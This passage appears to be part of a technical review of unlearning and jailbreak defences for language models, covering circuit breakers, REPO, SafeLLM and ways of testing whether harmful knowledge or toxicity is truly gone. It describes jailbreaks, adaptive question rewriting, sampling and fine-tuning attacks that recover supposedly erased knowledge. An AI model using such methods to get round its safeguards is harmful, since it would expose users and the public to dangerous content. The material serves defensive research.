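The length of RMU's target, c, needs a lot of tuning, according to Zou and colleagues. Their own method does without a target. It only requires the new hidden state of a harmful text to be orthogonal, or at right angles, to the old one. They measure this by cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors in the same direction, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones:

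L(break) = max(0, cosine similarity of h and h₀), on harmful text

L(keep) = ‖h − h₀‖, on ordinary text

Taking the maximum with zero ends the push once the two vectors are at right angles. Without it, training would continue until they pointed in opposite directions. The weights of the two terms change during training:

loss = α · (1 − t/2T) · L(break) + α · (t/2T) · L(keep)

where t is the current step and T is the total number of steps. At the start only the breaking term counts. Its weight then falls steadily while the other rises, until each has a weight of α/2 at the end.

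For Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, Zou and colleagues applied this loss at layers 10 and 20. They trained a small set of added weights and left the original weights unchanged, so anyone who could remove the added weights would have the original model back. Training took 150 steps, or 20 minutes on one GPU. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) needed 500 steps to get a good result on the models it tested, which is still a short training run.

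An uncensored model wrote the harmful requests and answers. Llama-3 already refuses most such requests, so the researchers deleted the request from some examples and kept only the answer. Training then covered the internal states that arise when a refusal has failed. The retain set contained ordinary conversations, harmless questions that sound harmful and, for Llama-3, examples of correct refusals. Leaving the refusals out of the retain set made the model harder to attack but less capable.

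In one example, the trained Llama-3's hidden states departed sharply from the original's while it was still processing the opening words of a harmful answer, before it had generated any text. A model interrupted this way may produce incoherent text, much as RMU's models do. Zou and colleagues suggest that a detector could pick up the change, stop the answer and show the user a proper message. The trained models resisted jailbreaks much better, and Llama-3's MT-Bench score fell only from 8.05 to 8.00. Several members of the team worked at Gray Swan AI, a security company, and they used the technique in a model called Cygnet.

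The circuit breakers paper also tests a detector that leaves the model unchanged. A small classifier reads the model's hidden states at every token and replaces the answer with a refusal when it finds signs of harm. The better of two versions blocked attacks nearly as well as circuit breakers, although the attackers did not know it was there. A company that offers its model only through an API, without publishing the weights, could therefore get much of the benefit by monitoring instead of unlearning.

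When Zou and colleagues used RMU's loss in their own training procedure, it failed to converge. Drawing a new random target at every step worked as long as the target's entries were all positive, but the cosine loss was more stable.

They also trained separate models on six categories of harm. Each model resisted requests in its own category well, but its protection against other categories depended on how similar they were to the one it was trained on. Training on cybercrime alone generalized less than training on broader categories. Orgad and colleagues found that different harms depend partly on the same weights, but training circuit breakers on one kind of harm evidently does not affect all of those shared weights, so a developer who wants less hate speech should include examples of it in the training set.

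### REPO: making toxic text look benign inside

*Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (Mohammadi Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2026) presents REPO, a method that moves the hidden states of toxic text towards those of a benign continuation of the same prompt. The benign target is there because the user still needs a useful reply. A broken answer may be acceptable when someone asks for help with a weapon, but it is a worse outcome when the user has asked for nothing forbidden and the chatbot merely risks replying with contempt.

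The training data consist of 24,576 prompts taken from Wikipedia sentences, each with two machine-written continuations, one benign and one deliberately toxic. The researchers attach a discriminator, a tiny neural network, to the model's last layer. It reads the hidden state of one token at a time and outputs q, the estimated probability that the token comes from a toxic sequence. Its loss is the usual one for a two-way classifier:

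L(disc) = −average of [d · log q + (1 − d) · log(1 − q)]

where d is 1 for tokens from toxic sequences and 0 for tokens from benign ones. At each step, the training program updates the discriminator to lower this loss and updates the language model to raise it:

loss for the language model = α · L(retain) − (1 − α) · L(disc)

L(retain) is the KL divergence between the original and current next-token probabilities on the benign text. Without this term, the model could defeat the discriminator by giving every token the same useless hidden state. The term penalizes changes to the model's predictions on benign text, so most of the change must be in the hidden states of the toxic text. If the two kinds of text became indistinguishable, the discriminator could do no better than q = 0.5 for every token, and its loss would settle at log 2, or about 0.69.

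The training targets the last layer because the model computes the score of each possible next token from that layer's hidden state h with a linear formula, W · h + b. If h is the same after an insult as after a polite phrase, the next-token probabilities are also the same, so the model is no more likely to continue in an abusive tone after the insult.

Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues scored toxicity with Perspective API, the service used for Quark. On GPT-2 Small, the average score on the paired data fell from about 0.28 to 0.096 with REPO, compared with 0.139 with negative preference optimization, 0.151 with direct preference optimization and 0.153 with RMU. These figures are average toxicity scores, not the share of continuations that were toxic. The model predicted Wikipedia text almost as well as before, with perplexity rising from 28.0 to 28.2.

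The advantage was smaller on RealToxicityPrompts, a separate collection of prompts that tend to provoke toxic text. REPO scored 0.21 and negative preference optimization scored 0.24, compared with 0.51 before unlearning. The results for two larger models varied more.

| Average toxicity score | GPT-2 Medium, paired data | GPT-2 Medium, RealToxicityPrompts | Gemma 2B, paired data | Gemma 2B, RealToxicityPrompts |
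|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.281 | 0.513 | 0.208 | 0.486 |
| REPO | 0.116 | 0.206 | 0.083 | 0.215 |
| Negative preference optimization | 0.143 | 0.230 | 0.247 | 0.439 |
| Direct preference optimization | 0.144 | 0.224 | 0.146 | 0.244 |
| Circuit breakers | 0.120 | 0.332 | 0.160 | 0.412 |
| RMU | 0.215 | 0.363 | 0.206 | 0.356 |

REPO had the lowest score in every column. Circuit breakers nearly matched it on GPT-2 Medium's paired data but did much worse at reducing toxicity on the unfamiliar prompts. RMU's scores make it look better than it is, because GPT-2 Small trained with RMU mostly produced gibberish in response to toxic prompts.

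The two preference methods may be better than this comparison suggests. The researchers set β to 0.5 for both methods on both GPT-2 models. At that value, training almost stops pushing against a toxic continuation once it has become 10,000 times less likely (for direct preference optimization, relative to the benign continuation). A smaller β would have sustained the push for longer.

The models were also very small. GPT-2 Small has about 124 million weights and Gemma 2B has a little over two billion. None of the three had been trained as a chatbot. Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues chose them so they could examine the effects layer by layer and token by token. They did not use human judges or a second toxicity classifier.

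On a sample toxic text, REPO's changes were concentrated in the later layers and on the toxic tokens, while circuit breakers altered whole layers and RMU's changes were scattered across tokens and layers. When the researchers gave the discriminator the average of several tokens instead of one token at a time, REPO's changes spread out too, and the trade-off between reducing toxicity and preserving ability got worse. This supports their view that judging each token separately makes the method precise. REPO also withstood later fine-tuning better than most of the other methods.

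REPO tries to erase whatever distinguishes toxic from benign text in the last layer, which could make a chatbot worse at recognising abuse when it helps moderators. The researchers did not measure this effect. They checked general ability with Wikipedia text and, for Gemma 2B, the MMLU exam, neither of which would reveal a loss of that skill.

### SafeLLM: tracing a harmful word to its source

Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SafeLLM*, try to find the part of the network responsible for a harmful answer before changing anything. They concentrate on the feed-forward part of each layer, which processes each token's hidden state separately. Its output is a sum,

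output = m₁ · v₁ + m₂ · v₂ + … + mₙ · vₙ

in which each v is a fixed vector stored in the weights and each m is an activation, a number that depends on the input. One can think of the v's as stored memories and the m's as how strongly the present text calls up each of them. Each term makes some next tokens more likely and others less likely.

SafeLLM first has the model answer a prompt. An outside classifier and the model itself each score the answer for harmfulness, and SafeLLM combines the scores. If the combined score passes a threshold, SafeLLM calculates how strongly the feed-forward terms promoted each token in the answer and selects the token they promoted most. It then switches off the feed-forward output of one layer at a time to find the layer whose output, when removed, most reduces that token's probability.

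The program finally calculates a change Δ to that layer's output weights W:

minimise ‖(W + Δ) · K(harm) − V‖², subject to ‖Δ · K(benign)‖ ≤ θ · ‖K(benign)‖

K(harm) stands for the layer's internal inputs when it promotes the harmful token, V for the output it should give instead, and K(benign) for the inputs from harmless text. θ limits how much the layer's response to harmless text may change. This problem has an exact solution, so the program can compute the edit directly. In practice, Li, Wu and colleagues edit several of the most influential layers.

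The method was tested on Vicuna-7B, Llama-2-7B-Chat and GPT-J-6B. In a reply to an unfamiliar request about forging documents, the probability of the word "counterfeit" fell from 0.35 to about 6 in a billion. On Vicuna, setting the limit θ to 0.2 left the model's helpfulness rating at about its original level, while setting it to 0.5 cut the model's win rate against a reference model from 66.6% to 45.8%.

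However, jailbreaks succeeded about as rarely after Safe Unlearning, which does no tracing, and on Llama 2 Safe Unlearning did slightly better in one of the two main tests. Tracing shows where to edit the model, but it has not yet produced a clearly safer one. Li, Wu and colleagues call the forgetting "irreversible", but they tested it only with new prompts and did not try to restore the behaviour by fine-tuning.

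Selecting individual tokens works better for some harms than for others. Instructions for making a particular substance may be hard to write without naming it, but a writer can express contempt without using any particular word. For example, "How clever of you to have worked that out" can be an insult or a compliment.

### Toxicity at many depths

Atil and colleagues' knowledge objective, which was similar to RMU's, cut toxicity by only 2–3%. To find out why, they trained probes at several layers of Llama-3.1-8B. A probe is a simple classifier that separates toxic from non-toxic text by its hidden states, and it gives the direction in which the two differ at that layer. The cosine similarity between these directions was below 0.5 for most pairs of layers, and it was especially low in the early layers. Pushing hidden states along one fixed direction therefore misses much of what marks a text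 as toxic at other layers.

Their alternative uses a separate direction for each layer:

L(forget) = average over toxic texts of [(h₁ · w₁)² + (h₂ · w₂)² + … + (h₉ · w₉)²]

Here hᵢ is the hidden state of the text's last token at the i-th chosen layer, and wᵢ is the direction the probe found there. Each product is zero when hᵢ and wᵢ are at right angles, so minimising the loss removes the toxic component at all nine layers (three early, three middle and three late) without constraining the rest of the hidden state. The retain term keeps the hidden states of Wikipedia text pointing in their original directions, and the program adjusts the balance between the two terms during training.

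This objective reduced toxicity by 6–24%. On Llama-3.1-8B, applying it to one or two layers had almost no effect, while groups of three or more did better on average. The choice of layers mattered nearly as much as their number, and combinations that included middle and late layers tended to do best.

Atil and colleagues weigh forgetting against lost ability by multiplying (1 − toxicity) by the MMLU score, rescaled so that guessing scores zero. By this measure, Llama-3.1-8B improved from 0.34 to 0.43, but the other three models gained only 0.02 or 0.03. RMU left all four at or slightly below their starting scores.

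RMU often failed on knowledge as well as toxicity, so these results are weaker evidence than they appear that a method for removing knowledge fails on toxicity. On a similar combined score for hazardous knowledge, RMU raised Mistral-7B from 0.28 to 0.40 and left the other three models almost unchanged. The variant that Atil and colleagues designed for knowledge did better on three models but scored 0.00 on Llama-3.1-8B, which by their formula means general knowledge had dropped to the level of guessing. Li, Pan and colleagues succeeded with RMU on Zephyr-7B, a fine-tuned Mistral-7B, and on two other models. Some of RMU's poor record on toxicity may therefore come from its sensitivity to the model and the settings.

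REPO also complicates the explanation because it applies its loss only at the last layer, yet it reduced toxicity more than any of the methods compared with it. One likely reason is that its discriminator keeps learning. If the model stops representing toxicity in one way, the discriminator can learn to detect another. RMU's random target, by contrast, is unrelated to toxicity, and the probe directions stay fixed throughout training. REPO's updates can also reach every earlier layer, while RMU changes only three. Acting at many depths may be one way to deal with toxicity, but not the only one. Atil and colleagues did not test REPO and used a different toxicity classifier, so their percentages cannot be compared with REPO's scores.

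A developer who wants to remove both toxic style and harmful knowledge can use the same design for each, with one loss term for forgetting and another for retaining, but the forgetting term probably needs to differ. For hazardous knowledge, disrupting the hidden states at a well-chosen depth can be enough, because a wrong answer about a pathogen is acceptable. For toxic style, training needs to change the toxicity signal wherever it appears and leave the model able to say something civil instead.

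The data also differ. A rude reply usually has a polite counterpart that REPO can pair it with, but it is less clear what the harmless counterpart of a dangerous laboratory protocol would be. Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues expect REPO to work for unsafe skills too, but they tested it only on toxicity. Li, Pan and colleagues alternated between biology and cybersecurity examples during training, and a developer could alternate between toxicity and hazardous knowledge in the same way, with a different loss for each. Each goal would still need its own test, because a low WMDP score does not indicate that a chatbot is less toxic.

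## How to test whether a behaviour is gone

Researchers usually test whether a model has unlearned toxic language by having it generate text and grading that text with another program, often Perspective API. The evaluations of Quark and REPO both used it. In *Bye Bye Perspective API* (2026), Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues found 241 papers that use or study it. Jigsaw, the Google subsidiary that runs the service, says in its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* that it will keep it running until 31 December 2026 and won't help users move to another tool. After that, nobody will be able to repeat the old measurements or grade a new model on the same scale. Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text, but these can't be used to grade text that a new model writes.

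### Toxicity scores

Perspective scores each text between 0 and 1 without information about who is speaking to whom, so an ironic compliment and a sincere one with the same wording get the same score. Hartmann and colleagues cite studies in which it missed implicit hate and flagged replies that argued against hate. It also scores only the first 501 characters, or roughly 80 words of English, so a chatbot reply that turned abusive in its second paragraph could still get a low toxicity score.

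Jigsaw scaled its toxicity score on a collection of texts that was half toxic and half clean, unlike any real stream of chatbot replies, so the score is not the probability that a reader would find a text toxic. Each research team also chooses its own cut-off.

Jigsaw also retrained the system without numbering the versions. When one team regraded the RealToxicityPrompts collection with a later version, it labelled 49% fewer prompts toxic, and the ranking of 37 language models on a public benchmark changed. A developer who compared this year's score with one published several years ago could mistake a change in the grader for successful unlearning. Grading the old and new models at the same time avoids this.

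### Verdicts from another model

Measuring the attack success rate requires judging which replies are harmful. When there are thousands of replies, researchers usually use a second language model to judge them. This model can take the conversation into account, but its judgements depend on its instructions and on where the researchers set the cut-off. A low rate is also poor evidence that the behaviour is gone if the attacks were weak.

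A judge that checks only for harmful content will also pass a model that produces gibberish. *Leak@k* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) tested a Zephyr-7B model that had unlearned hazardous biology through negative preference optimization. The model answered open questions with gibberish, and the judge found no leaked knowledge.

Multiple-choice exams don't need a judge, but they have the same weakness. The same model scored 26% on four-option questions, about the same as guessing. When the researchers added a fifth option, "Sorry, I don't know the answer", the model chose it more than 90% of the time, so its earlier score mostly reflected a habit of avoiding the original four options. A model can also choose the wrong letter and then reveal the hazardous information in its explanation.

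### The probability of a known answer

Perplexity can reveal a harmful answer too rare to appear in a sample of replies. But it applies only to the wording tested. Training can also make every answer on a subject less likely while leaving the correct one more likely than the others.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tested publicly available models that had unlearned cybersecurity knowledge. Both worked at Anthropic, Shone as a fellow. They compared the probabilities each model gave to the full text of the possible answers, instead of asking it for the letter of a multiple-choice answer. Of 23 unlearned models, 14 still ranked the correct answer first on most of the questions they had got right before unlearning, according to a Chinese news report on the research, 新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026). Some of the 23 had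 scored close to 25% on the ordinary multiple-choice exam.

Toxic language has no correct answer to rank, so the nearest equivalent would be to compare an insulting continuation with a polite one for the same prompt, using pairs like those in REPO's training data. Even then, a model might avoid the insult in the test pair but use a different one.

### Probes of hidden states

A probe that fails to find knowledge shows only that one kind of classifier could not detect it at the layers tested. Li, Pan and colleagues found that probes did little better than guessing after RMU. Yet Łucki and colleagues recovered almost all of a model's unlearned biology knowledge by altering its internal activity.

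A probe's success at telling abusive from civil text is also ambiguous evidence that the behaviour remains, because a model that never writes abuse may still need to recognise it.

Changing the network and watching what happens gives stronger evidence. In several of the unlearned models that Shone and Dunlap studied, resetting a few dozen neurons to their earlier state brought some correct answers back to first place, 新智元 reports. One of the models they studied has about 460,000 neurons. For two other unlearning methods, cancelling a single shift in the hidden states raised the share of questions on which the correct answer ranked first from 32–47% to 72–84%. Knowledge that returns after such a small change must still have been in the weights. Failing to bring it back would be weaker evidence that it is gone, because another change might have worked.

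### Why one answer per question misleads

A chatbot normally draws each token at random according to its probabilities, so it can answer the same question differently each time. Many benchmarks use greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token. If the first token has a 60% chance of starting a refusal and a 40% chance of starting a harmful answer, greedy decoding will always produce the refusal.

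Taking one random sample doesn't solve the problem. If a proportion p of the answers to a question are harmful, the chance of getting at least one harmful answer in k independent samples is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model gives a harmful answer 1% of the time, a tester who asks once will see nothing wrong 99% of the time, but a user who generates 100 responses has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of getting at least one harmful answer. A tester needs about 300 harmless samples in a row to conclude with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%.

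An average over many questions doesn't show how the harmful answers are spread across them. Suppose that 1% of all answers to 1,000 questions are harmful. Each question might get a harmful answer 1% of the time, or ten questions might get one every time and the rest never. With 100 samples per question, about 630 questions would get at least one harmful answer in the first case and only ten in the second. To tell these cases apart, a tester has to ask each question many times.

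Reisizadeh and colleagues turned this idea into a measure called leak@k:

leak@k = expected value of max(S₁, S₂, …, Sₖ)

Each S is the score of one sampled answer, from 0 for no leak to 1 for a complete leak. If the score can only be 0 or 1, leak@k is the chance that at least one of k answers leaks. The researchers drew 200 answers per question and averaged over every set of k answers among them, which gives a steadier estimate than drawing only k.

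The researchers tested a Llama model with one billion weights on TOFU, a benchmark of questions about invented authors. A separate model checked whether each response implied the correct answer. The table gives the average leak@k over the questions about forgotten authors.

| Model | 1 sample | 8 samples | 128 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 28.8% | 63.5% | 88.6% |
| Gradient ascent with a retain term | 26.1% | 57.0% | 83.5% |
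| Negative preference optimization | 20.6% | 47.6% | 74.5% |
| Never trained on the forgotten authors | 16.9% | 38.0% | 62.2% |
| RULE | 0.1% | 0.6% | 4.1% |

The model in the fourth row had never read about these authors, yet it still produced a correct answer to 62% of the questions within 128 tries, presumably because many answers are easy to guess. An unlearned model should therefore be compared with this row, not with zero. Negative preference optimization had closed about 69% of the gap between the original model and this baseline when measured with one sample, but only 53% with 128 samples. Repeated sampling did expose remaining knowledge, but much less than the 74.5% suggests.

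Guessing is an even bigger problem for multiple-choice questions. Ten random guesses at a four-option question include the right answer 94% of the time, so a multiple-choice score that rises with the number of samples is poor evidence of leaked knowledge.

RULE, Reisizadeh and colleagues' own method, repeatedly samples answers from the model during training and adds any leaks to the forget set. The resulting model gives correct answers far less often than a model that never learned them, so it must be avoiding them. A privacy team would find this a poor imitation of retraining, but a safety team might welcome it. Reisizadeh and colleagues use the same kind of automatic measure to pick out leaks during training and to evaluate the finished model, so their results may overstate how well the method works.

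Sampling settings also affect how much a model leaks. Temperature controls how evenly the model spreads probability across tokens, and top-p restricts each choice to the smallest group of tokens whose probabilities together exceed p. When top-p was 0.2, leakage hardly grew with more samples, even at a high temperature, because the model could never draw the unlikely first word of a forgotten answer. Once a model does draw that word, the rest of the answer often becomes very likely. A tester should therefore use the deployed chatbot's settings and any others that its API lets customers choose.

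### Forgotten authors under adaptive questioning

Users can also change the question, and *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when they do. The team, from the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Microsoft, fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on all 200 TOFU authors and then applied six unlearning methods to the same model.

Four of the methods, RMU, negative preference optimization (NPO), SimNPO and AltPO, change the model's weights. SimNPO is a variant of NPO that drops the comparison with the original model, and AltPO is a variant that also rewards plausible alternative answers. The other two methods, SPUL and ICUL, do not change the weights. SPUL adds a short series of learned vectors to the input, and ICUL puts examples in the prompt, including a wrong answer to the question.

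The standard measure was Forget Quality, which compares the model's behaviour on the forgotten questions with that of a model never trained on them. It is the p-value of a statistical test, so a score near 1 means the test found no clear difference. With only two forgotten authors and 40 questions, the test could easily miss a real difference. SPUL scored 0.266 and ICUL 0.405, but both scores fell almost to zero with 20 forgotten authors. The researchers therefore attacked only the other four methods.

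A second language model rewrote each of the 40 questions in eight ways and tried again when an attempt failed. A third model scored each reply from 0 to 1 for how much of the correct answer it revealed, and any score above 0.2 counted as a leak.

| Method | Forget Quality | Leakage under adaptive questioning |
|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | – | 87.5% |
| RMU | 0.765 | 84.3% |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 75.3% |
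| SimNPO | 0.999 | 74.7% |
| NPO | 0.919 | 72.8% |

SimNPO had an almost perfect standard score but leaked nearly as much as the model that had unlearned nothing. Leakage varied greatly with how the question was asked. It was lowest for multiple-choice versions, at 45–70%, so a benchmark that relies on that format may miss much of the leakage. *Forgotten, or just hidden?* (2026), a November post on Microsoft Research's blog, describes the results as a gap between appearing to forget information and resisting attempts to recover it.

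The gap is probably real, but the leakage figures are less reliable than they look. One of the researchers checked ten replies by hand and agreed with the automatic verdict on seven. In one case, the model said an author's parents were an architect and a journalist, when the father was a florist and the mother a game developer. The automatic judge still gave this reply a leakage score of 0.739. In another case, the model revealed the correct answer, but the reply's score of 0.190 fell just below the cut-off.

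Gupta and colleagues also report that the judge's scores correlate strongly (0.924) with ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap with the correct answer. But Reisizadeh and colleagues found that word overlap gives high scores to wrong answers on the same benchmark, TOFU, because most of the words in its answers only repeat the question. The judge may make the same error, so the correlation is limited evidence that its scores are accurate.

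The study also gives no leakage rate for a model that never saw the authors. In the leak@k study, such a model got 62% of questions right within 128 tries, so much of the 73–84% could be guesswork. The comparison with 87.5% is still informative because the same judge graded all the models.

When the researchers translated the questions into seven languages without adaptive rewriting, only 2.95% of the replies counted as leaks. This time they measured leaks by word overlap, with a cut-off of 0.3. Word overlap can miss a correct answer in another language or script, so the zero rates for Arabic, Hindi and Japanese are hard to interpret.

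The study tested only facts about invented people, not toxic or harmful text, so its percentages don't measure how often an unlearned chatbot would write abuse. The model had also learned these facts in a brief round of fine-tuning, whereas toxic language and harmful know-how come mostly from pretraining and are likely to be more widely spread through the weights. Still, a good score on plainly worded questions does not predict how a model will respond to someone who keeps rephrasing. This should apply at least as strongly to insults, which can be worded in far more ways than an author's birthplace.

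### The worst result across several attacks

In *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms*, Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya (2026) tested five unlearning methods on WMDP's hazardous-knowledge questions, which are closer to disallowed behaviour. They report the usual score and the highest score from any of three jailbreak methods. They also used a language model to write 100 harmless expert questions for each subject, similar to the hazardous ones. A human expert checked the cybersecurity questions but not the biology ones.

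The biology results for Llama-3-8B show why the ordinary score isn't enough. Guessing scores 25% on the hazardous questions.

| Method | Hazardous, asked plainly | Hazardous, worst jailbreak | MMLU | Harmless neighbouring questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 69.1% | – | 60.1% | 100% |
| RMU | 25.0% | 28.1% | 40.2% | 26% |
| SimNPO | 26.1% | 60.1% | 37.1% | 29% |
| OrthoGrad | 27.4% | 62.5% | 53.8% | 38% |
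| NPO | 29.5% | 54.2% | 49.0% | 36% |
| ELM | 33.2% | 49.1% | 53.9% | 48% |

OrthoGrad adjusts each forgetting step so that it conflicts less with the retain set, and ELM trains the model to write about the subject as a novice would. RMU and SimNPO look equally successful when the models are asked plain questions. Under the most effective jailbreak, the SimNPO model recovered most of the score it had lost, while the RMU model's score hardly changed.

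Diamant and colleagues take this as evidence that RMU erases knowledge more robustly. On this model, though, RMU also cut the general exam score by 20 percentage points and left the model close to guessing on harmless biology. Attempts to extract hazardous biology will fail on a model that can no longer answer any biology questions. RMU did better on Zephyr-7B, where the worst jailbreak reached 36.4% and the general exam score fell by only about one point, but the score on harmless neighbouring questions still fell from 98% to 47%.

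Their worst-case score leaves out the unmodified questions, which can be more effective than any of the jailbreaks. SimNPO's Zephyr model scored 45.6% on unmodified biology questions and 41.4% under the "worst" jailbreak. A developer who adopts this measure should include the unmodified questions.

The five worst results in the table all came from an attack that needs access to the model's weights. The two attacks that use only prompts never raised a Llama model's biology score above 26%. A tester limited to prompts would have found almost nothing wrong with SimNPO's model, although someone with the weights could recover most of its knowledge. There are exceptions, such as on Zephyr-7B, where a prompt-only attack raised ELM's biology score from 26.6% to 54.1%, more than the attack that used the weights.

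### Testing a deployed chatbot

Anyone with an API account can run a good part of a convincing test. They can write new questions, adapt them to the chatbot's replies and sample each one many times with realistic settings. They need enough samples to support their claim. For example, about 30,000 harmless answers in a row would support the claim that fewer than one in 10,000 answers are harmful. They can have people check a random selection of the automatic judge's verdicts, including replies it passed. They can also ask harmless questions close to the forbidden ones, to check that the chatbot isn't safe only because it refuses too much or no longer makes sense.

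Outsiders who test a chatbot or API are testing the whole service, including any filters. If a filter blocks a reply, they can't see what the model would have written, so they can't tell whether unlearning removed the behaviour. The provider can turn the filters off and compare the model with the version from before unlearning and, ideally, with a similar model that never learned the behaviour. Without such a baseline, nobody can separate the effect of unlearning from what the model could never do or could produce by guessing.

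An outsider with only API access usually can't measure the probability of a chosen harmful answer. The API may return the probabilities of a few likely tokens at each step, but these won't cover a very unlikely answer. Probing hidden states or resetting neurons requires the weights.

Showing that a behaviour is gone also requires training the model further. In a test designed by Deeb and Roger, an attacker fine-tunes the model on some of the supposedly removed facts. If the model then recovers other removed facts that nobody could guess from the first set, those facts must have remained in the weights, because the training data did not contain them. In their experiments, accuracy on these other facts recovered to 88% of its level before unlearning, according to 新智元. Toxic language needs a different version of the test, because a model trained on some insults learns to insult in general. The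 tester would have to compare how quickly the unlearned model and one that was never toxic learn to produce insults, and repeat the training several times because results vary between runs.

A customer with a fine-tuning API could attempt part of this, but someone who can only send prompts could not. A provider can also replace the model or adjust its filters without notice, as Jigsaw did with Perspective, so an outsider's test result holds only for the day of the test unless the provider offers a fixed version.

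## Resistance to jailbreaks and its price in refused harmless requests

Refusal training has to teach a model to recognise a harmful request however it is worded, whereas Safe Unlearning and circuit breakers train against the harmful answers. Those answers vary much less than the requests because they have to contain steps that work, so training against them should protect against jailbreaks that haven't been invented yet.

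This argument assumes that different disguises of one request lead the model to much the same answer, which is easy to believe. Because no developer can list every harmful answer, it also assumes that training on the forget set suppresses harmful answers outside it. It is far from obvious that unlearning how to steal a car would make a model worse at explaining how to build a bomb.

### The ripple effect

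Zhang, Yang and colleagues at Tsinghua University found that the effect does spread, which they called the ripple effect. They randomly split 200 harmful requests from the public benchmark HarmBench into 100 for training and 100 for testing. The training data contained no jailbreak prompts.

The researchers prepared seven versions each of Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. For comparison, they trained one version only on ordinary conversations. The others also went through refusal training, direct preference optimization with a large or a small β, RMU, circuit breakers or Safe Unlearning. The researchers then gave each version the unseen requests unaltered, inserted into ten handwritten jailbreak prompts, and rewritten by an automated method that adapts to the model's replies. The table gives the share of unseen requests that received an answer a classifier judged harmful.

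| Training | Llama, asked plainly | Llama, handwritten jailbreaks | Llama, automated rewriting | Mistral, automated rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conversations only | 25% | 67.8% | 80% | 73% |
| Refusal training | 17% | 54.3% | 69% | 65% |
| Direct preference optimization, large β | 0% | 24.1% | 48% | 41% |
| Direct preference optimization, small β | 0% | 0.2% | 14% | 25% |
| RMU | 0% | 0.5% | 9% | 52% |
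| Circuit breakers | 0% | 3.9% | 7% | 19% |
| Safe Unlearning | 0% | 0.8% | 15% | 26% |

When harmful requests were rewritten automatically, refusal training lowered Llama's rate of harmful answers only from 80% to 69%, while Safe Unlearning lowered it to 15%. When given the start of a harmful answer, Llama finished it for 88% of the unseen requests after refusal training and for none after Safe Unlearning.

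On Llama, automated rewriting succeeded about as often on the training requests (14%) as on the unseen ones (15%), so almost all of Safe Unlearning's protection carried over. Less carried over on Mistral, where the rates were 17% and 26%, even though the comparison version was about equally vulnerable on both sets. On three Qwen2.5 models with 3, 14 and 32 billion weights, Safe Unlearning cut the success rate of handwritten jailbreaks from 43–46% to at most 0.6%, with little change in general ability.

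Zhang, Yang and colleagues conclude that a defence works only if it makes harmful answers unlikely enough. The gap between refusal training and the other defences supports this, but once harmful answers are very improbable, something else must determine whether a jailbreak works. On Mistral, harmful answers were far less likely after Safe Unlearning than after circuit breakers (a perplexity of 763,000 compared with 21,500), yet automated rewriting succeeded somewhat more often against Safe Unlearning.

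These success rates are also imprecise. With 100 requests, a measured 15% is compatible with a true rate of about 9% to 23%, so the gap between Safe Unlearning and circuit breakers on Llama may be partly chance. The tests also used greedy decoding, which misses harmful answers the model gives only occasionally. The starting rate of 80% probably overstates how vulnerable the published Llama model was, because even training on ordinary conversations can weaken a model's refusals.

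*From Theft to Bomb-Making* did not test whether unlearning theft alone would protect against requests about bombs, although its title suggests it would. All 200 requests came from one benchmark, and the half used for training already ranged from illegal downloads to poisoning a city's water. Zou and colleagues had found that the protection from circuit breakers spread less well to dissimilar harms.

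### Why training on some harms affects others

To explain the ripple effect, Zhang, Yang and colleagues mapped the hidden states of the original Llama model so that texts with similar hidden states appeared close together. Plainly worded harmful requests formed one group. Adding jailbreak prompts moved the same requests into new groups, which would explain why refusal training failed to block them. Harmful answers, however, stayed in one group, separate from harmless answers, even when they concerned quite different crimes. The researchers think that making some of these harmful answers less likely makes the others less likely too.

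Many of the answers also begin with a phrase like "Here's a plan", and answers about unrelated crimes repeat advice such as using false identity papers. But the training also affected details specific to unseen requests. At one position in an answer about hiring a killer, the probability of the word "criminal" fell from 0.51 to about 0.00004.

The map suggests, but doesn't prove, that the grouping causes the effect. A better test would be to unlearn answers from one part of the group and see whether the effect weakens with distance from that part, but the researchers don't report one. Some of the grouping may also reflect the style of the one uncensored model that wrote the harmful answers.

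Later work suggests that different harms are only partly alike inside a model. Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety*, studied 11 categories of harm in three models. For each category, they averaged a model's hidden states over 100 harmful requests and subtracted the average over 100 harmless requests with nearly the same wording. This gave a direction v for that kind of harm. A mixed set of requests gave a general direction g in the same way. They then removed the general direction from each category's direction:

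category-specific part = v − (v · ĝ) ĝ

where ĝ is g scaled to length 1. To see what was left, they added the category-specific part to a model's hidden states while it read a harmless instruction, then asked the model whether the instruction could cause harm. In Qwen2.5-7B, the part specific to hate, harassment and violence raised the share of "yes" answers by 61 percentage points, compared with 5 points for illegal activity. The ranking of the 11 categories was similar in all three models.

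Hate therefore seems to have a strong signal of its own, besides what it shares with other harms. A forget set made up mostly of instructions for crimes might leave that signal intact. This is a guess, because Park and colleagues studied requests rather than answers and did not unlearn anything.

Sasaki, Nakayama and colleagues (2026), in *Exclusive Unlearning*, provide more direct evidence against the argument from similar answers. They used gradient ascent to make four models, with 1 to 7 billion weights, unlearn 40,000 harmful examples, while also training them to answer medical questions. Afterwards, none of the models gave a harmful answer to a plainly worded request, but jailbreaks still succeeded on 21–42% of attempts. Their map of hidden states suggests that jailbreaks worked because they move harmful requests towards the region of ordinary requests, which the unlearning had barely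 affected.

The Tsinghua researchers got much better protection from 400 times fewer examples, so the number of examples can't be what mattered most. Safe Unlearning differs from this gradient ascent in several ways, including its added training on refusals and its retain set of general conversations. Results also vary widely between models. When Sasaki and colleagues tested Eraser, the limited form of gradient ascent, jailbreaks succeeded less than 1% of the time on one model and more than 40% on another. Protection can evidently spread when answers are similar, but it doesn't always.

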